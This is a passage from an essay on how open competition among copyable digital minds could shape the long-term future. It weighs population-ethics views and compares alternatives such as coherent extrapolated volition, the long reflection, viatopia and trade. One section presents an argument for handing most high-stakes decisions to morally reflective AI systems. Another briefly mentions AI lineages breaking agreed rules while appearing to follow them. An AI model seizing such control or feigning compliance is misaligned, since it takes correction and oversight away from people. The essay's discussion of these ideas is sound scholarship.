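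The values of *p*, *c* and the other quantities are guesses. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures from which to estimate *p*, so they drew 400,000 combinations at random from ranges they chose for illustration. Shocks had a probability between 0.1% and 5%, and helping took between 2% and 50% of output. With no rewards and no self-repair, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for people to survive in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised the survival figure to 36.4%. Four changes made together raised it to 99.7%: more frequent shocks, less output used for helping, more accurate targeting and a lower required share. The results therefore depend heavily on quantities nobody has measured, and Lo and Zhao warn that none of these percentages is a probability that people will survive.

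## Population size and quality of life under competition

Lo and Zhao's model includes the number of people and AI instances but not how well they live. If some AI systems can feel, this omission matters a great deal, because competition could fill the future with minds that each have barely enough to keep running. How bad that would be depends on whether having many lives can make up for each one being poor, and on whether poverty would make a designed mind unhappy at all.

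### Why copying leads to subsistence

A population has reached the Malthusian limit when each member has only enough to survive and produce a replacement. Hanson argues that our descendants will reach this limit, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2009). As long as enough people can choose how many children to have, Hanson expects a group with a heritable inclination to double every century to become a substantial part of the population. If the group starts at 1% of the population and everyone else only replaces themselves, it makes up 91% after 1,000 years. Hanson thinks the economy can't keep doubling that fast, so income per person would fall until people can't afford more children.

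Wages for digital workers could fall to the cost of running them within months. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that manufacturers will keep supplying hardware for new copies as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. Suppose a digital worker earns 10 units a month and costs 1 to run. Each new copy then gains its owner 9 units a month, so owners keep copying. If wages halve each time the number of workers doubles, they fall to 1 once the workforce has grown tenfold. A human population that doubled every 25 years would take 83 years to grow that much, but copies that doubled every month would take less than three and a half months. In practice, the new workers would also build machines and power stations, which could hold wages up for a while. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall when natural resources become the limiting factor.

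A wage that keeps a digital worker running could be far too low to feed a human. In a quotation in *What the Future Holds*, Hanson says the few remaining biological humans might still live well while most of our descendants consume little more than they need to survive. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also expects humans to do well if they own capital, can keep it, and don't multiply too much. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), doubts that they could keep it. He points out that emulations could think so fast that they experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of them had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be about 40%. This calculation assumes the same risk for every generation, but a property system that had already lasted fifty generations would probably be safer than a new one.

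### Could the copies stay rich?

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, gives an initial list of six ways to avoid this outcome and warns that people often call something inevitable because they haven't thought of the exceptions. Readers of *Superintelligence 18* discussed at length one possible exception, in which the law would treat all the copies of one person as a single family with one vote and one basic income. A family that made more copies would then divide only its own resources.

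Suppose ten such families have 100 units each. Nine of them each support ten members on 10 units per member, and the tenth supports 95 members on about 1.05 units per member. The tenth family then contains more than half of all individuals. As one reader pointed out, most minds would live near subsistence even though nine in ten families had chosen not to. The same reader asked how families that live well would defend their property against families that put everything into competing.

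Shulman and Bostrom consider limiting reproduction directly, by requiring parents to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs or to get a permit under a quota. To show that this needn't discriminate against digital minds, they imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, and argue that societies would then restrict human reproduction too. Without restrictions, a universal basic income would soon run out of money. An equal payment to every mind would shrink below what a human needs. If the government instead paid whoever benefited most, the money would go to digital minds, because the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year. But a country that limits copying still has to compete with countries that don't, which is the problem Bostrom's proposed singleton is meant to solve.

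### Weighing numbers against welfare

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. *Population Ethics*, an online guide, covers five approaches, starting with the total view, on which the better outcome has more total well-being, with lives worse than not existing counted as negative. On the average view, the better outcome has more well-being per person. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the results, so a new life improves the outcome only if its well-being is above that amount.

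In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that, on the total view, any population of excellent lives is worse than some sufficiently large population made up entirely of lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses a worse version, in which the larger population also contains people in extreme suffering. On the total view, slightly more than 200,000 lives at welfare 0.05 outweigh 1,000 lives at welfare −10.

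The other views avoid this but have other problems. If everyone has a welfare of −10, adding someone at −9 counts as an improvement on the average view because it raises the average, although that person's life is terrible too. With a critical level of 1, adding 1,000 lives at 0.05 counts as a loss of 950, while adding 100 miserable lives at −5 counts as a loss of only 600.

Some philosophers deny that we have any reason to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this person-affecting view, we have no duty to fill the future with happy digital minds, but we also have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Asymmetric versions add a duty not to create lives that are bad for those who live them.

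Most people seem to judge the future more by its inhabitants' character than by their number or quality of life. In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a 2013 study in which people evaluated possible societies of 2050. They cared mainly about how honest, warm and friendly the inhabitants would be, and very little about population, pleasure or poverty.

### Sharing 1,000 units

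In the repugnant conclusion, population size can grow without limit. Competitors have to divide limited resources, and this changes the result. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, each life uses *c* units, and its welfare is ln *c*. Each further unit then does less good than the one before, and a life on exactly 1 unit has a welfare of zero. The resources support 1,000/*c* lives, so total welfare is

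1,000 × ln(*c*)/*c*.

The slope of this function is 1,000 × (1 − ln *c*)/*c*², which is zero when ln *c* = 1. The total therefore peaks when *c* is about 2.72.

| Units per life | Lives | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total with a critical level of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 230 | 2.30 | 130 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 368 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 952 | 46 | 0.05 | −906 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | −117 | −0.11 | −1,228 |

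If competition drives consumption down to 1.05 units, there are 584 more lives than at the peak, but total welfare is about seven-eighths lower. So even someone who accepts the total view, and with it the repugnant conclusion, has no reason to welcome this outcome. Matching the total welfare of the 100 lives at 10 units would take about 4,720 lives at 1.05 units, which would need nearly 5,000 units of resources.

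Even if competition makes the economy grow faster, a competitive world at 1.05 units per life in this example would need about eight times the resources of the best-run world to match its total. At 0.9 units, extra resources would make matters worse, because they would support more lives that aren't worth living.

The subsistence level depends on the price of hardware and energy, while the point at which life becomes worth living depends on what the life is like, so there is no reason for the two to coincide. If a mind needed 3 units to keep running, competition would produce 333 lives with a total welfare of 366. No other possible population would do better, because the 2.72 units per mind that would otherwise maximize the total would be too little to survive on. On the total view, the Malthusian limit is therefore the best possible outcome if a mind with barely enough resources to exist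 already has a good life.

### Hanson's defence of poor lives

Hanson comes close to saying this about emulations in a blog post, "Poor Folks Do Smile", and at much greater length in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Caplan quotes passages in which Hanson points out that incomes near subsistence have been normal for almost all animals, and were normal for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. He adds that emulated workers would escape most of the hardships of poverty today. They needn't feel hungry, ill or exhausted, most of their work would be fairly interesting, and they wouldn't feel inferior, because nearly everybody else would be equally poor.

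He himself seems to judge outcomes by total value. When accused of indifference, he replied in a 2016 Econlib comment that a fall in the total value of the future universe from 5.0 to 4.9 would be a huge harm if the total is huge.

In a comment under a review of *The Age of Em* (2016), someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that a typical emulation would live about 10% above subsistence. That margin greatly affects total welfare when life at subsistence has close to zero welfare. In the example, living 10% above subsistence raises total welfare from 46 to 125 if subsistence is 1.05 units, and from −117 to −10 if it is 0.9 units.

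Caplan objects that no parents would feel better about their child's poverty if they learned that most animals have been just as poor. That is true, but a life can be much worse than a middle-class one and still be worth living. His stronger objection is that if emulations can feel pain, their owners could use it to make them work. Hanson had replied in the book that employers in modern industry hardly ever use pain, which suggests it isn't useful. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers did. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them very well.

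So the answer depends partly on whether an emulation can leave. But Caplan also expects owners to copy only the most docile workaholics they can find, and threats would add little to such workers' output. His two predictions are hard to reconcile, at least for the same workers.

Hanson asks people who dislike this future to consider it from the point of view of its typical residents, as parents should listen to a child before disowning him. This is good advice for judging the details. But if Assadi is right that the residents of almost any future will find their own future reasonable, their attitudes are poor evidence of their welfare.

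### Which mood earns most

In the 1,000-unit example, welfare depends on consumption, as it does to some extent for people. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that this might not hold for emulations, because engineers could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, owners would choose whichever mood brought the highest return, so the workers' welfare would depend on which moods are productive.

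If owners set the welfare of each of 952 workers at 1, the total is 952, more than two and a half times the best result in the earlier example. If they set it at −1, the total is −952. A slight difference in output could decide which happens, regardless of how much welfare is at stake. If contented workers produce 1% more than anxious ones and their owners reinvest the gain, the anxious lineages fall behind as lineage B did, and the reverse happens if anxious workers produce 1% more.

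Some evidence suggests that a good mood is an advantage. In surveys around the world, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and their recent feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness helped people survive and reproduce, it might also help emulations compete. Bostrom considers this a weak inference, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit a modified emulation. For example, cheerfulness might have evolved to show others that a person was healthy and well connected, and an employer who can inspect a worker's software doesn't need that signal.

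Bostrom suggests that happy workers might waste energy or have creative ideas their employers don't want, and that a gloomy fixation on avoiding mistakes might be best for most jobs. He imagines a runner on a steep treadmill whose next break, which will also be his death, is due in 49 years. He presents this as a possibility nobody can rule out, not as a prediction. He also thinks the most productive mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

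Because so much is uncertain, he sees great value in keeping someone able to intervene, and in giving minds a way to end their lives if those lives become permanently worse than nothing. Under open competition, no one would be able to intervene. Steering could be cheap if miserable workers are only slightly more productive than contented ones, since a tax of a few per cent on miserable workers would then make contented ones the better investment. But like Bostrom's subsidy for eudaemonic minds, the tax would require a reliable test of what a worker feels.

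### Why pain may have been stronger than pleasure

Shulman and Bostrom explain why natural selection may have given animals more intense pain than pleasure. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing. A few seconds of eating or mating matter far less, since starving takes weeks. Hunger, boredom and tolerance also limit how long a pleasure lasts. Designers could leave out these limits and build minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human agony.

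Competition would give them a reason to do so only if it gave them an advantage. By the same reasoning, the balance of pain and pleasure should depend on how much a mind can suddenly lose or gain. A worker with an hourly backup loses at most an hour in an accident, which makes extreme pain less useful, and one brilliant idea might earn its lineage a million new copies, which makes extreme pleasure more useful. But if a single serious mistake could lead customers to abandon a whole lineage, it would be worse for the lineage than any fire is for an animal. The human balance therefore needn't persist, but this argument doesn't establish which way it would move.

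Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They expect such beings partly because digital minds can multiply so fast. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses the well-being of each individual with the number of individuals. The distinction matters here because competition directly favors minds that multiply, but favors well-being only where it helps a mind support itself.

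Competition would also determine how large the minds are. If a mind's welfare grows with the square root of its size, 1,000 units of resources spent on minds of size 0.01 produce a hundred times as much welfare as the same amount spent on minds of size 100. If welfare grows with size to the power 1.5, the large minds produce a hundred times as much as the small ones for the same resources. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and employers would choose the size that works best either way.

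Lives might also be short. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to cause minds to be deleted as soon as a newer version can use the hardware better. Suppose a computer produces 1 unit of welfare a year while running a new mind each day. If only experiences count, the year is as good as if one mind had lived through all of it. But if each early death counts as a loss of more than 1/365 of a unit, the losses exceed the welfare produced and the year is bad overall.

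### Workers who feel nothing

Pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate an artificial worker. Bostrom suggests that advanced systems might act on an explicit representation of their goals, without anything that corresponds to pleasure or pain. They might not be conscious at all, as in his 2004 scenario of minds that outsource their thinking to modules.

*Digital Minds* treats it as an open question whether consciousness has any commercial value. It mentions researchers who hope to make AI more capable by giving it a global workspace, a mechanism that shares information across the whole system. Some theories associate this mechanism with consciousness. If consciousness is commercially valuable, the number of conscious minds could grow very rapidly, because the software is easy to copy.

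If consciousness doesn't help digital workers compete and they end up without it, they add nothing to total welfare. On the total view, this is worse than 952 lives barely worth living but better than 1,111 lives that are slightly bad. The world Grace feared, in which nobody experiences anything, would be an enormous waste, but a world of suffering workers would be worse.

### A trillion copies of one life

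Competition would also tend to make copied workers more alike, since an employer who has found the best accountant has little reason to run the second best. Millidge's plankton example suggests that many types of worker would survive, but workers with different skills could still have much the same experiences.

MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem, and he developed the Saturation View with the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly to solve it. He compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Variety seems better to him, but almost all theories of population ethics imply the opposite. If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare of its best-off member while their lives stayed different, the world would improve, because some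 people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so any theory that considers only welfare levels ranks the two as equal. Such a theory must therefore rank Homogeneity above the original Variety.

MacAskill gives several reasons to value variety for its own sake. Most people with an extremely long life wouldn't choose to repeat the best experience for ever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Michelangelo's *David* also seems to be worth more than any replica of it. He considers the reply that variety only seems valuable because it helps people learn, or because they should hedge when they don't know what is good, but thinks this explains only part of the intuition that variety matters. The comparison with a long life isn't entirely convincing, because a person who repeats one experience misses all the others, while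 a copy of a person loses nothing when other copies exist.

The Saturation View puts every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. A good experience lights up its own place and the area nearby, more brightly if its welfare is higher, but the brightness levels off as more experiences of the same kind are added. The value of a world is the total brightness from its good experiences minus the total from its bad ones. In MacAskill's simplified version there are nine places, and an amount of welfare *x* at one place gives a brightness of

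*x*/(*x* + 1).

Suppose for simplicity that no light spreads to nearby places. If 90 units of welfare are all of one kind, the brightness is 90/91, or about 0.99. If the same welfare is spread evenly over nine kinds, the total brightness is 9 × 10/11, or about 8.2. The first unit of any one kind adds a half to the brightness, and the thousandth adds about a millionth.

MacAskill avoids the repugnant conclusion by adding the condition that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the map. No number of them can then equal a world full of wonderful ones. One of his reasons is that some good experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely pleasant form. Another is that the condition fits our judgement that the repugnant conclusion is false. Building a theory to fit such a judgement is reasonable, but the theory then gives little independent reason to reject the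 conclusion.

The default version treats good and bad experiences alike, so the badness of suffering levels off too. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that once the value of some kind of bliss and the badness of some kind of torment have both reached their limits, moving countless people from bliss to torment could be worth it to give one person a tiny new pleasure. MacAskill admits that his view has implications for very bad worlds that are hard to accept, but he thinks any theory will have similar ones if it doesn't allow a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to outweigh a large benefit that is certain.

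The objection is especially serious for a future produced by competition, where the most likely disaster is a vast number of copies of one unhappy worker. On the default Saturation View, the trillionth copy adds almost nothing to the badness of the world, while on the total view it adds as much as the first. The total view seems right here, since the trillionth copy suffers just as much.

### What would count as success

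The theories therefore set different tests for selection:

| View | Selection succeeds if | A result that looks good but fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total | It produces more welfare overall than other uses of the same resources | A large workforce whose lives are barely worth living, when fewer and richer lives would have a higher total |
| Average | Welfare per mind is high | Rich humans alongside many poor but mildly contented copies |
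| Critical-level | Typical lives are well above the critical level | Any number of lives that are good but below that level |
| Person-affecting, with a duty to avoid bad lives | People alive now do well and no new minds have bad lives | Trillions of happy minds whose arrival ruins existing people |
| Saturation | Very good experiences of many kinds exist | Endless copies of the best single life |

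Open competition passes the average and critical-level tests only if the most productive mood happens to be a very happy one. In that case it would also pass the total test, but it would still need to produce variety to pass the Saturation test.

Shulman and Bostrom look for an arrangement that would do well on several views. Giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and 0.01% to humans, would be about 99.99% as good on the total view as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might still find it more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything themselves, because the digital economy would be so rich. To make the arrangement last, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and that design their successors to want the same.

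Under open competition, even this small gift is a handicap, as lineage B's 1% was. The lineage that makes the gift would take about 46,000 periods to shrink to one-hundredth of its rival's size, but that is only about 126 years if minds copy themselves daily.

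## Selection compared with other long-term aims for advanced AI

Under open competition, nobody could choose or protect an arrangement like Shulman and Bostrom's. Other writers propose alternatives to competition for deciding what advanced AI should bring about: a prediction of what humanity would want, a long period of debate, bargaining between people with different values, or the moral judgement of the AI systems themselves.

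### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fear of AI Hanson compares to a fear of change, made the oldest of these proposals in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

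Yudkowsky's AI would predict what all of us would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a firm and consistent wish among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

Predictions of what people would come to want get less reliable the further they go. Yudkowsky calls a predicted wish distant if it would be hard to explain to the person's present self, spread if it is unpredictable, and muddled if it contradicts itself. He wants the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop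 anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

The programmers' first version is only a starting point. The AI would work out what procedure people would prefer to this one, and could replace itself with that procedure. Yudkowsky considers this the main advantage over a list of moral principles, which provides no way to correct its own errors. A list also leaves things out. In his illustration, if human psychology has 245 drives, ten principles cover at most ten of them.

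He mentions evolution only briefly, in a list of ways to wipe out humanity that are easier than building a friendly AI. One is to design a self-improving system with no fixed target, and his example is directed evolution. In his view, an AI that rewrites itself is safe only if some well-chosen goal stays the same throughout, and the only constant under selection is the advantage of multiplying.

Values that give no competitive advantage would fare much better under this proposal than under open competition, because they count as long as people would still want them on reflection. But nobody knows how to build the procedure, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that he might scrap the idea within a year. An AI powerful enough to carry it out would also be a singleton, with all the risks of one.

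### Taking time to decide

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord would leave the thinking to living people and give them far longer to do it. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity first secures its long-term potential and then takes its time to consider what it wants. Ord calls this the long reflection. The critical essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes a description of it as tens of thousands of years in which people have great technological power but don't move to the stars. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years.

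Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could reach a long reflection without first settling some of the questions they meant to reflect on. Eliminating the risk from pandemics and hostile AI might take political changes. MacAskill has also suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence beforehand, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main things a reflection should decide. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the proposal. His worry that a long pause might become permanent applies to a long reflection too, since somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to leave for other stars early.

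MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim. In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life. His provisional list of what it needs includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, many options left open, and debates in which better arguments win over time. He contrasts it with aiming at a fixed utopia, which people have always got wrong, and with solving problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

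The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds a precise definition in a footnote, where a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction therefore qualifies, although it badly fails the item on his list about catastrophes. A society certain to reach a future one-tenth as good as the best doesn't qualify.

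A competitive world would be a viatopia if open competition led to very good futures. MacAskill sees little reason to expect this from market and geopolitical dynamics, because he thinks very good futures are rare.

### Is a very good future a narrow target?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they like, on an Earth with its natural environment restored. They argue that even this could miss most of the possible value. It might be far too small, since a galaxy full of such lives could be billions of times better. Its people might also mistreat digital minds or be wrong about what makes a life go well.

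One suggestion is to treat a future's value as the product of many factors, so that a very low score on any one of them makes the whole future's value low. If there are five factors, each independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that their product is above one half is less than one in a thousand. If the future's value were the average of the five instead, the chance would be 50%.

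The target is narrow if the factors multiply and much wider if they add. Multiplying seems right for the number of lives and how good each one is, but less obviously right for knowledge or natural beauty, which might add something to a world that is already good without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure value by gambles. For many futures that seem truly wonderful, they think we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of that wonderful future. They admit this isn't intuitively obvious, and say that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to choose it. Anyone who wouldn't even hope for this gamble has a reason to think the target is wider than MacAskill and Moorhouse believe.

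A narrow target can still be easy to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series and by the same two authors, points out that engineers managed to build aircraft and wings evolved more than once, even though very few arrangements of metal can fly and very few genomes produce a working wing.

Selection finds a narrow target only where reaching it raises fitness, and the intermediate steps usually have to raise fitness too. Wings, for example, evolved because flying helped animals survive and reproduce. In the five-factor example, suppose selection raises three factors to 1 because they help competitors win, and leaves the other two to chance. The chance of a mostly great future then rises from under 0.1% to about 15%. If winning also forces another factor down to 0.1, the chance is zero, however well the rest turn out.

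Agents can bring about good outcomes without valuing them, which the essay compares to a ship's crew who don't care about reaching an island but will get there if their pay depends on it. Some valuable things may come about this way, because agents with almost any goal will want knowledge and impressive engineering. But they will probably end up with less of both than agents who want these things for their own sake, just as someone who buys books to be well read ends up with fewer than a collector. Steered selection would reward agents for producing good outcomes, so it works only if whoever sets the rewards can recognise those outcomes.

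### Agreement and trade

If people come to agree on what is good and act on it, they can aim for it directly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen. People with different values now agree that health and wealth are good largely because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want will start to want different worlds.

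More reflection could drive people's moral views further apart. The Forethought essay describes moral thinking as a partly random walk. Suppose each person's view moves one step up or down a scale at random every year. After *n* years, two people who started together are typically √(2*n*) steps apart, which is 14 steps after a century and 141 after ten thousand years. If good arguments also pull each person 1% of the way back towards the truth every year, the typical gap levels off at about 10 steps. Whether a long reflection brings people together therefore depends on whether such a pull exists, and a pull towards a popular mistake would have the same effect.

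MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have only a weak tendency to converge on the same moral goals, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to end up with exactly the same view. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

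They also don't expect wealth to make people much more generous. The world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Some groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create minds that have both. Trade helps less when groups each want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, because every galaxy one group gains is lost to the others.

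Trade is much better than open competition for values that don't help their holders win. If a group with a thousandth of all resources and a 1% disadvantage in growth had to compete, its share would keep shrinking. By trading, it could get most of what it wants, provided the others don't mind giving it up. But it needs secure property and something to offer, so it does better if it bargains before competition has shrunk its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favor bargaining early because people who are already very rich mostly want things they can never have enough of, which makes them harder to satisfy with few resources.

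Threats could undo all of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her, and people sometimes carry out their threats. MacAskill estimates, in draft work, that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of comparable good things. At ten times, a world that spends 5% of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things has 0.95 − 0.5, or 45%, of the value it could have had. If the share reaches about 9%, the bad cancels all the good. Selfish competitors that make credible threats could also take resources from those who care about others, which would make caring a disadvantage.

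Before these arguments, MacAskill thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future would be less than 1% of what is possible. He now estimates 5–10%, based on personal judgement rather than a model.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI

AI systems might converge and act on what they learn even if people don't. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving them most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, and expects AI systems to become more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid change. The essay argues that they should follow the moral facts if there are any. If there aren't, they should act as a parliament of the views that people would reach on reflection. If half of humanity would end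 up wanting to maximise total welfare, for example, that view would get half the seats.

Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for handing control to AI systems. The systems must have no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, stay willing to change their minds, and otherwise have stable preferences. They must also be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, humans should have a legal way to take back control.

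Much of the case is an argument about selection. It holds that values will drift over long periods unless somebody fixes them, and that without a deliberate effort they will drift towards whichever values spread best. Fixing today's values would be as bad as letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs. The future will therefore be alien in any case, and it is better shaped by reflection than by competition. This seems right, but slow drift still leaves people time to notice and respond, so they needn't hand over power soon.

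The hardest condition to check is skill at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at it than the best humans. But a handover does the most good where the systems are right and nearly all humans are wrong, and human judges are most likely to mark those answers as mistakes. The essay compares a human veto over AI to a chess amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen, but nobody can see who has won an argument about ethics as easily as anyone can see who has won a chess game. The author accepts that ethics is hard to verify and plans to address the problem in a later piece.

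To prevent anyone from building a system that serves its owner, governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. If each of three models has a 10% chance of approving a disastrous plan and their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. But if they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same writing, the chance could be as high as 10%.

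One route the essay favours, giving AI systems political rights, would bring selection back. Under this plan, AI systems would come to make nearly all decisions because they would be so numerous. With one vote per mind, the lineage that copies itself fastest would gain the most votes. A careful lineage that limited its numbers would lose elections, just as it would lose a contest for resources. To prevent this, people would have to limit copying or adopt a voting system that doesn't depend on numbers before the handover.

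### Five questions

| Proposal | Who or what decides | How mistakes are corrected | Values that don't help in winning | What people must know first | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Whoever multiplies fastest | Rivals replace those who fail | Shrink, unless their holders can wait or defend themselves | Nothing to start it, but a good result needs fitness to match value | Nobody has the power to stop it |
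| Steered selection | Whoever sets the rewards, then competition | Rule-makers change the rewards | Survive if the rules reward them | How to measure what deserves reward | Yes, while the rule-makers keep control |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI's prediction of humanity's considered wishes | The AI revises its method or shuts down | Count if people would still want them | How to build the AI and its first method | Yes, if the AI predicts that people would want it |
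| Long reflection | People, after long debate | More debate | Survive while the peace holds | How to remove nearly all serious risks | Yes, until people act on the result |
| Viatopia | Left open | Options stay open and debate continues | Survive if many moral views keep a place | Which conditions lead to very good futures | Partly, though MacAskill wants it to be hard to overturn |
| Trade | Everyone with resources | New bargains | Survive if their holders have something to offer | How to enforce deals and prevent threats | Not where contracts are unbreakable |
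| Handover to reflective AI | Tested AI systems | The systems keep reflecting | Depend on the systems' judgement | How to recognise good moral reasoning | Only if the systems respect the legal way back |

Open competition requires the least knowledge to start, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the best future looks like. It also corrects errors without anyone having to notice them, as when a badly run firm goes bankrupt. But it corrects only errors that make a competitor lose, so it would not correct a civilisation that prospers by treating its digital workers cruelly.

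The alternatives can protect weak values only from competitors they can control or keep out. If one civilisation spends ten thousand years deciding what to do with the stars while its neighbour settles them, the first may have no stars left by the time it decides, even if it decides well. Each alternative therefore relies on one of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future: world government, strong coordination or strong defence.

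### How reflection can go wrong

A long reflection also gives selection among ideas plenty of time to act. Ideas spread from mind to mind partly because they are memorable, comforting or useful to powerful people. Suppose a true belief and a false rival start with equal numbers of believers, but the true one passes to each new generation 1% less reliably. After ten thousand years, or 400 generations of 25 years, the false belief would have more than fifty times as many believers, because 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.018.

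The Forethought essay treats this danger as serious and describes hypothetical ideas so catchy that most people who hear them adopt them and can't give them up. Yudkowsky suggests that his AI might exclude some kinds of cultural spread from its predictions, such as whatever makes trashy television popular. MacAskill wants debates in which better arguments win, which is a plan to steer selection among ideas. It depends on someone knowing how to design debates that reward truth more than persuasiveness.

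Whoever sets up a process of reflection can also steer it toward their own ends, so a selfish group that writes the first version of the procedure doesn't have to win any arguments. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Yudkowsky insists that the programmers in his proposal deserve no more say than anyone else, but he accepts that they choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different results.

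The opposite danger is settling too early. MacAskill thinks the first wave of space settlement could begin within years or decades of explosive growth driven by AI, and would claim essentially every resource that will ever be within reach. Anyone who wants to influence how those resources are divided has to act before then, probably long before moral debate has finished. An early bargain protects values that compete poorly, but it commits people to views they haven't examined. A reader of MacAskill's viatopia essay suggests remaining in a viatopia forever and never giving a final answer. That avoids settling on a mistake, but a society that always keeps every option open could never use resources irreversibly, for example by burning a star's fuel.

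### Combining them

Competition and reflection can be mixed, for example by letting lineages compete within limits that everybody has agreed on. The parties could ban theft and carrying out threats, restrict copying, and allow free competition in everything else. This would deal with robbery and extortion, and a tight enough limit on copying would keep wages from falling to subsistence. But selection would still act on every trait the rules don't cover. If the rules protect wages but not enjoyment, and joyless workers produce slightly more, future workers will be well paid but joyless. Lineages would also gain by breaking the rules while appearing to follow them.

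Another mixture is to let many communities experiment under common rules. MacAskill's notes in the Forethought newsletter mention Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar, as is MacAskill's own "morally exploratory world", where he expects the best societies to win through people's free choices. He is relying on selection, with a community's fitness depending on whether people want to live in it. Letting communities experiment also preserves the variety that Hanson worries about losing, and people in a bad community can see better ones nearby.

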